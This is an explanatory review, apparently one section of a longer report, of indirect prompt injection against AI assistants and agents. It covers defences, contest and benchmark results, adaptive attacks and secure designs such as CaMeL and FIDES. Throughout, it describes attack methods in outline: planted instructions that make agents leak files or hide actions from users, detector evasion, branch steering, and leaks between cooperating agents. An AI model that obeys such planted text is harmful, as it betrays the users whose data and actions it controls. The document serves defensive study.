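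Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request outweighs anything in an email or web page. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes two published versions of this training, StruQ and SecAlign. Both use special markers to separate instructions from data, and remove any copies of those markers from outside text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. StruQ trains the model on examples in which the correct response ignores an instruction planted in the data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that follow the trusted instruction over responses that follow the planted one.

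Marking retrieved text doesn't require changing the model. In a method called Spotlighting, the harness wraps the text in delimiters, replaces its spaces with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.

A classifier, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield, screens the text for signs of an attack. A second language model can do the same job if prompted to flag injections, but running it on every email costs much more.

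Other detectors use a model's internal activity instead of the text. TaskTracker compares this activity before and after the model reads the retrieved material, and a simple classifier flags changes that suggest the model has drifted from its task. The monitored model doesn't have to be the one that runs the assistant, so TaskTracker can also protect assistants built on closed models.

### The defences in the LLMail-Inject contest

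The LLMail-Inject contest tested these defences against people who knew which ones they faced. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The simulated email assistant ran on either Phi-3, a small open model, or GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy. After each attempt, participants learned which requirements their email had met but never saw the assistant's answer.

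In the first phase, about 24,400 of the 371,000 submissions produced exactly the tool call the attacker wanted. Detectors flagged about 21,400 of these, which left 3,000 complete successes, or less than 1 percent of submissions. The assistant called the email tool in response to 4 percent of the emails that escaped detection, compared with 19 percent of those that a detector flagged. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which wording that gets past a detector tends to be worse at steering the model.

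| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 43–49% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Not a detector | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 90–99.8% |
| Model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | 99.8% | Not reported |

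The first numeric column covers teams that tried the GPT-4o mini version of the contest's fourth level, where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email. The last two columns come from a replay after the contest, in which the researchers ran each detector on attacks that had triggered the email tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. Ranges cover different versions of the same defence.

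The judge caught 99.4 percent of the attacks in the replay, yet about a third of the teams that faced it on the fourth level with GPT-4o mini got past it. The replay included attacks designed for other defences, while those teams designed theirs for the judge and could keep trying. The average of 506 attempts leaves out teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raise it, so it doesn't represent a typical attacker. It still suggests that a judge slows attacks down a lot.

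Text classifiers did worst because many of the successful attacks read like ordinary work email, which is full of legitimate instructions. The Microsoft researchers who helped run the contest had no obvious reason to make Prompt Shield look weak, since it is a Microsoft product. The judge's lead over TaskTracker is less certain, because the two newer versions of TaskTracker caught more of the second-phase attacks than the judge did.

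None of the detectors flagged any of the harmless emails in the replay. But those emails were synthetic, and the researchers had calibrated the detectors with only 300 of them. Even with no false alarms in 300 emails, the true false-alarm rate could be about 1 percent. If one email in 10,000 were an attack, users would then see about 100 false alarms for every real attack and would soon ignore the warnings.

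With longer prompts, spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3, perhaps because the model could no longer make sense of the altered text. An assistant could score well on this test simply because it can't read its user's email.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist that rejected close variants of earlier attacks. In that phase, nobody beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o mini. This is the contest's best evidence for layering defences, but the organisers changed so much at once that they can't tell which changes helped.

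### Why older benchmarks made models look safer

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed contest attacks on models that had not taken part.

| Model | Attack success on older benchmarks | Attack success on LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% on AgentDojo | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | Not reported | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign | Under 5% | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | At most 0.2% | 22.8% |

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark from 2024 that gives a tool-using assistant everyday tasks in a simulated environment and plants instructions in what the tools return. Benchmarks like it typically contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from a few fixed templates. A defence can learn to recognise the templates without learning to recognise an injection. Even a simple text classifier cuts the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 8 percent, while the contest's classifiers missed about a third of the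 attacks or more. (AgentDojo also missed most of the attacks that worked in GitInject's live tests.)

People wrote the contest attacks in many styles. Many used social pressure or a plausible business reason instead of an obvious command. Meta SecAlign's training worked on the kind of attack in the older benchmarks and carried over only partly to other kinds, so its score of 32 percent doesn't mean that the training failed.

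The replay rates depend on which attacks are included, so they don't estimate how often a stranger's email would succeed. But the replay tested every model on attacks from the same contest, and GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o.

Newer models also did fairly well against fresh attacks. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on techniques from successful contest entries. Ninety (18 percent) worked on GPT-5.4 mini and ten (2 percent) on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

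A small test on GPT-4o suggests that the attacks are not specific to email assistants. When the researchers gave the model the role of a coding agent analysing a data file that contained the emails, 37 percent of the attacks still worked. Versions reworded for other goals succeeded 28 percent of the time at uploading a file and 45 percent at deleting a calendar event. The coding agent still had an email tool and was reading emails, so the test provides little evidence about assistants that edit software.

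### A public competition against 13 models

LLMail-Inject tested defences on two fairly weak models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested stronger models with no added filters. The security company Gray Swan ran it with government institutes and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

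The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing in its final answer that anything was wrong. For example, an agent checking for urgent mail might mark an important message as read and leave it out of the summary. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

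Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

However, the official success rates understate the risk in two ways. First, the researchers counted every trial as an attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Second, they counted an attack as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but then revealed it to the user, although finding out afterwards helps only a little if the user's files have already gone to a stranger. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, roughly twice its official success rate.

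| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not included | 16% |

The rates in the last column are so much higher because each of the 2,679 replayed attacks had already worked on at least one model. Even in the competition, participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

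A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar science scores but very different attack success rates. More capable Claude models resisted better than less capable ones (attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against Haiku 4.5), but the researchers think the company and its training methods matter more than ability. Meta SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was still among the open models that the researchers describe as generally less robust.

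Gemini 3 Pro's result suggests real progress over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because the replay set included attacks that participants had developed on the older one. But those made up at most 14 percent of the set, too few to explain a drop from 45 to 16 percent.

Many models shared some weaknesses. Small variations on one template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attack developed against the most resistant model will therefore probably work on other models too.

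Attacks succeeded least often in coding, at 2.5 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for operating a screen and 4.8 percent for other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because their coding scenarios, based on transcripts from real coding tools, looked more like companies' safety training material.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A benchmark with fixed attacks measures how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it. In the study behind the survey's 85 percent figure, Nasr and colleagues revised their attacks in response to each defence and defeated most of the 12 they tried. Dziemian and colleagues point out that such adaptive attacks have beaten defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

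Pandya and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained to separate instructions from data. Known handwritten attacks almost never worked on StruQ or SecAlign, and SecAlign also resisted the strongest automated attack in its developers' tests. Pandya and colleagues then designed an attack around how these models process text, and it succeeded up to 70 percent of the time. They had full access to the models' internals and the whole prompt, which an outsider attacking a commercial assistant normally wouldn't have. Their result undermines the claim that training creates a dependable boundary between instructions and data, but it doesn't measure the risk to someone using Copilot or Gemini.

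Companies can use adaptive attacks too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI's latest models already scored so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. An automated attacker can keep improving as the models do, although it may miss tricks that a person would think of.

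### What a 1 percent success rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a success rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose that one assistant in 100 always falls for an attack and the other 99 never do. The success rate per attempt is still 1 percent, but an attacker who sends the attack 100 times to the same assistant also has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding even once.

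VentureBeat reports that, without added safeguards, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model was operating a computer screen. After 200 attempts, the measured success rate was 78.6 percent. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have produced that rate, and 200 would have made success practically certain. Some test cases were evidently much harder than others, and in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts failed.

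The formula is therefore more useful as a caution about interpreting small percentages than as a forecast. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses to exploit, even in the most resistant models.

### What the vendors' own tests show

Anthropic's published results show large improvements during 2026. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on the company's figures, attacks on models operating a web browser without safeguards succeeded in 80.4 percent of cases against Opus 4.6 and 0.7 percent (one of 148) against Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 5, released in July, though that result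 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent.

Filters helped much more in some settings than in others. Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.6 from 80.4 to 7.4 percent, but they cut the rate for screen control only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent over 200 attempts.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
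| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figure comes from VentureBeat, the Gray Swan results from The Decoder, and the other two coding results from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read Anthropic's report on Fable 5. Although Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, its coding rate is higher, perhaps only because it faced a harder test.

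Even within one row, a percentage can be ambiguous. If 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 is extremely resistant. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. WorkOS reports a rate of 1 percent for Opus 4.5 against an attacker with 100 attempts. That appears to be the result after all 100, so applying the formula above to it would greatly exaggerate the risk.

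Companies also choose which results to emphasise. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. An outside review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both accounts can be true, because a model can improve on one test and do worse on another. Anthropic itself reported that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on its coding and computer-use safety tests.

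By September, robustness was improving again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5's resistance improved for web pages and tools but declined for text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text is a natural weak spot for a model trained to rank instructions by source, because it arrives inside the user's own message. An employee who copies a stranger's email into the chat gives that email the user's authority, much as a harness does when it loads a stranger's instruction file.

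All these tests measure models in settings that the testers built. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on the harnesses that companies use. The bounty's results should be more informative about finished products, provided that the organisers publish failed attacks as well as successful ones.

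It is also unclear why coding results are often so good. Dziemian and colleagues attributed them to the similarity between coding scenarios and safety training. WorkOS attributes Opus 4.6's perfect score to the coding environment, which allowed so few actions that even a fully compromised model could do little damage. If WorkOS is right, developers could get much of the same protection with a weaker model by restricting what it can do.

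## Can an assistant be designed so that planted instructions do little harm?

Training and filters aim to stop a model from following planted text. Some designers assume that the model will sometimes follow it anyway, so they build the harness to limit the harm.

### Two models with different jobs

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives emails, web pages or other untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

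If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller fetches the email and stores it under a label such as $VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the labels, so an instruction in the email to delete the inbox would reach only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

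Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because such an assistant would be harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could expose the privileged model to untrusted text. He learned of another flaw only two years later. The privileged model often needs a detail from the untrusted content, such as an address to write to. The quarantined model extracts that detail, so planted text can make it supply the attacker's address instead.

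### How CaMeL handles one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes this gap and proposes a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to close it. A capability here is a tag on a piece of data that records where it came from and who may read it. The idea is related to the tokens Hardy proposed for the confused compiler.

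Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Suppose the user says, "Send Bob the file he asked for in his last email." The privileged model, which has seen only this request and the list of tools, writes a short program along these lines:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
name  = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does Bob want?", email)
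file  = find_file(name)
send_email(to=contact("Bob"), attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It tags the email as outside content, and when the quarantined model returns a file name, the interpreter tags that name as derived from the email. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the recipient and the attachment against a security policy. It sends the file if the policy allows Bob to have it, and otherwise blocks the action or asks the user.

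Now suppose that Bob's email quotes a message from a stranger, who has planted instructions in it.

| Choice | Can the planted text change it? |
|---|---|
| Which tools run, and in what order | No, because the program was complete before the assistant opened the email |
| Whether to email anyone else | No, because the program has no line for it |
| Bob's address, taken from the user's contacts | No |
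| Bob's address, if the program takes it from the email | Yes, but the policy can block an address that came from outside content |
| Which file to attach | Yes, and the policy stops the wrong file only if Bob may not read it |
| The wording of a covering note based on the email | Yes |

The planted text can no longer add an action, but it can still misdirect one that the user requested. If it makes the quarantined model name the wrong file, and Bob is allowed to read that file, every check passes. Researchers call the sequence of actions the control flow and the values passed between them the data flow. CaMeL fixes the control flow in advance, but how well it protects the data flow depends on the policy.

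Someone has to write that policy and keep it up to date, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden. The design also completes fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give its completion rate on the AgentDojo benchmark as 67 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports a lower rate from a rerun of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent), compared with 59 for the rival. The 30 percent figure may be too low, because the rerun needed an adapter and a competitor had little reason to tune CaMeL.

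### Tracking labels with FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES chooses its actions one at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted. The confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, then a summary of both gets the label

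{Ann, Bob, Cara} ∩ {Bob, Cara, Dev} = {Bob, Cara}

Anything made partly from untrusted data also counts as untrusted.

The harness checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. Another allows information to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

If applied simply, these rules would leave an email assistant unable to do much, because everything it decided after reading one stranger's message would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in labelled variables, as in Willison's design, and shows the planning model only the rest. If the plan depends on whether any email asks for a meeting, a quarantined model can read the emails and answer yes or no. A policy can accept that answer because it is too short to carry an instruction.

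In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none with the rules on. The table shows how many legitimate tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
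| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Switching from an unprotected assistant to FIDES would reduce task completion from 84 to 50 percent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's completion rate is still 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary assistant under the same rules. A stronger model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

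Some of the failures are intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right actions depend on what the assistant finds. Only 5 percent of the email, calendar and file tasks are data-dependent, compared with over 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks. This is encouraging for office assistants, since most of their work can fit the design.

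### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
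|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before reading anything | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Supply false details |
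| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Supply false details |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the action chosen from that prompt |

The last pattern mainly protects against malicious users and text a user has pasted in. The others trade flexibility for safety. For example, an action selector can open the settings page for a customer but can't search a folder for anything that looks like a tax form.

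Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think three of the patterns suit an email and calendar assistant, because an outsider's message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. They think only one, the dual LLM, suits a software engineering agent. A coding assistant has to read an error message before it can select a fix, so planning everything in advance is much harder.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

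- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three, it must have human supervision or some other reliable check. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders or by sending only to trusted recipients. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers actions that change something without sending data out, such as deleting a meeting.

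Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in an answer. The rule also doesn't specify which actions within a permitted pair are safe.

### Checking only the doubtful actions

Fixed plans fail when a legitimate task takes an unexpected turn. Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, check the agent's actions against a plan but allow exceptions. Before the work starts, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls and records where each value should come from. Ordinary code approves any call that clearly matches. If a call doesn't match, or the code can't tell, the system calculates a score from 0 to 1:

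score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

A score of 0.8 or more approves the action, 0.5 or less blocks it, and anything between goes to the user. One of the four signals in the score is necessity, a language model's judgement of whether the user's task requires the action. If the model answers 0, the total can't exceed 0.3, so the action is blocked whatever the other three signals are. If it answers 1, the total can't fall below 0.7, so the action is either approved or sent to the user. Relying on a model's judgement in doubtful cases makes SIEVE more flexible than CaMeL, but it also means SIEVE can't offer the same guarantee.

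SIEVE still performed well in tests. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 12.0 to 0.3 percent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 89.7 to 87.6 percent. On AgentLure, a harder benchmark in which attacks look like part of the job, attack success fell from 33.1 to 5.9 percent and task completion from 100 to 97.5 percent. A stricter system that followed a fixed plan let through only 2.8 percent of the AgentLure attacks but completed just 42.5 percent of the tasks. When an attacking model that knew SIEVE's scoring rules rewrote each attack once, the success rate rose to 7.5 percent, and a persistent attacker could try more than once.

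All 19 successful attacks on AgentLure worked because the attacker had replaced instructions that the user told the agent to follow. In one, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, but the attacker had replaced the event's description with a request to share a budget file with an outsider. Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not have known which version was real.

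*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that vague requests caused trouble more widely. It tested ten defences with an automated attacker that revised its text after seeing which attempts worked. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. On GPT-4o mini, five of the defences had stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the revised attacks got past all of these except Progent, which limits the agent to the tool calls that the task needs.

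### Plans with branches, and agents that call other agents

Researchers who tried to extend CaMeL to new settings in 2026 found gaps in its protection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice or a page that fails to load. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo.

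The adapted system completed 62 (57 percent) of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model, could do unprotected. This measure is generous, because a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system completed only 31 tasks (28 percent).

A plan with branches also lets an attacker influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to the attacker's site through a step already in the plan. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same mouse click might close a notice or confirm a payment.

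In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 such attacks. The attacks succeeded 90.5 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8 percent against the adapted CaMeL, so a fixed plan alone gave almost no protection against them. The researchers then built COBRA, which sets limits for each branch in advance and checks the web requests and tool calls that result from a click. None of 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded.

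COBRA has drawbacks too. With Claude Sonnet 5 doing both the planning and the screen reading, the agent completed 140 of 361 tasks with COBRA and 184 without it. COBRA also needs a description of what each website's requests do. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In another test, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without these descriptions by misusing the site the user was already on, and none succeeded with them.

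The guarantee can also break when agents delegate work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes three CaMeL-protected agents working together. A user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A planted instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

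Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and never with the separate channels. The fix lowered task completion, but less for stronger models.

### Permissions, sandboxes, links and confirmation

Most developers can apply simpler limits without redesigning the assistant. Narrower permissions are the most dependable, because they still apply when the model follows an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Narrow permissions don't help when an attack requires only the permissions the assistant needs for its job, as GitInject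 found with misleading code reviews.

A sandbox contains damage from commands and programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that sandboxing an agent that analyses databases would not make it less useful, but they note that data could still leak through its analysis and charts. Similarly, Tallam and Miller note that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, planted text can still cause the agent to send data out.

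Blocking outbound links closes a route that many of the attacks on Copilot used. Willison's 2023 proposal recommended restricting links and images to approved addresses, though several vendors later approved sites where an attacker could collect stolen data. Even without links, an assistant could persuade its user to copy private text to another site.

Asking users to confirm actions is the most familiar safeguard and the hardest to evaluate. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Meta and the CaMeL paper raise similar concerns. These are plausible, but none of these sources measured how often users approve a harmful request. The best evidence is indirect. Invariant Labs reported that many users allow all tool calls automatically, and Liu and colleagues reported that developers often turn approval off to save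 time. Willison also cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. His case suggests that expertise is not enough, though one case can't show how common such mistakes are.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user could miss private data concealed in a draft, and that reviewing an email is much harder through a voice assistant than on a screen. If the assistant asked for confirmation only before messaging outsiders, an attacker could still use it to mislead the user's colleagues. CaMeL makes confirmation more useful by asking for it less often. In the example above, the user would see a request only if the policy couldn't settle whether Bob should have the file, and the request could show that the file's name came from an email.

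### Can the problem be solved?

Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", and David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there may never be a complete fix. But Debenedetti and colleagues claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". These positions are compatible because Meta and David C are describing the model, while the guarantee covers what the whole system can do. It holds even if planted text fools the quarantined model every time. Debenedetti and colleagues also say that prompt injection is not fully solved.

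The guarantee also requires the user's request to be genuine, so pasted text remains a danger. The policy has to be right too, and models may increasingly write it. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared the limits COBRA generated with those a person had specified, 28 of 30 sets were correct, but one was too strict and one would have allowed an unauthorised action. Some leaks also fall outside the definition of harm. FIDES prevents the assistant from copying secrets into a forbidden message, but an observer might still infer something from which tools it calls. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL, such as when the number of requests an assistant makes depends on a secret value.

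Researchers disagree about how much usefulness to give up for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe while it depends on current models, and recommend building agents that do less. Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic, because better planners can anticipate more situations without seeing untrusted text. Better planning won't help with a request such as "do what this email says", because the user has made the assistant's actions depend on the outside text.

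Neither approach reliably prevents false summaries. A model that can't reliably ignore planted text may write one, and a system that controls actions won't stop it, because the user asked for a summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES then sends on as planned. They could forbid untrusted text in outgoing messages, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of email. When they reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, they also excluded those that changed only the text and not the assistant's actions, so their count of zero doesn't measure whether the summaries were true.

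Corrupted judgements are harder still to guard against, because a wrong answer can do harm even when its format is restricted. A yes or no is too short to carry a new instruction, but a wrong "yes" about whether a pull request is safe could get malicious code merged. Labels can show that the answer came from a stranger's text, but the system needs independent evidence to tell whether it is true, such as the direct check of the mailbox that Wu and colleagues built. No such check exists for most of what people ask an assistant to summarise or judge.
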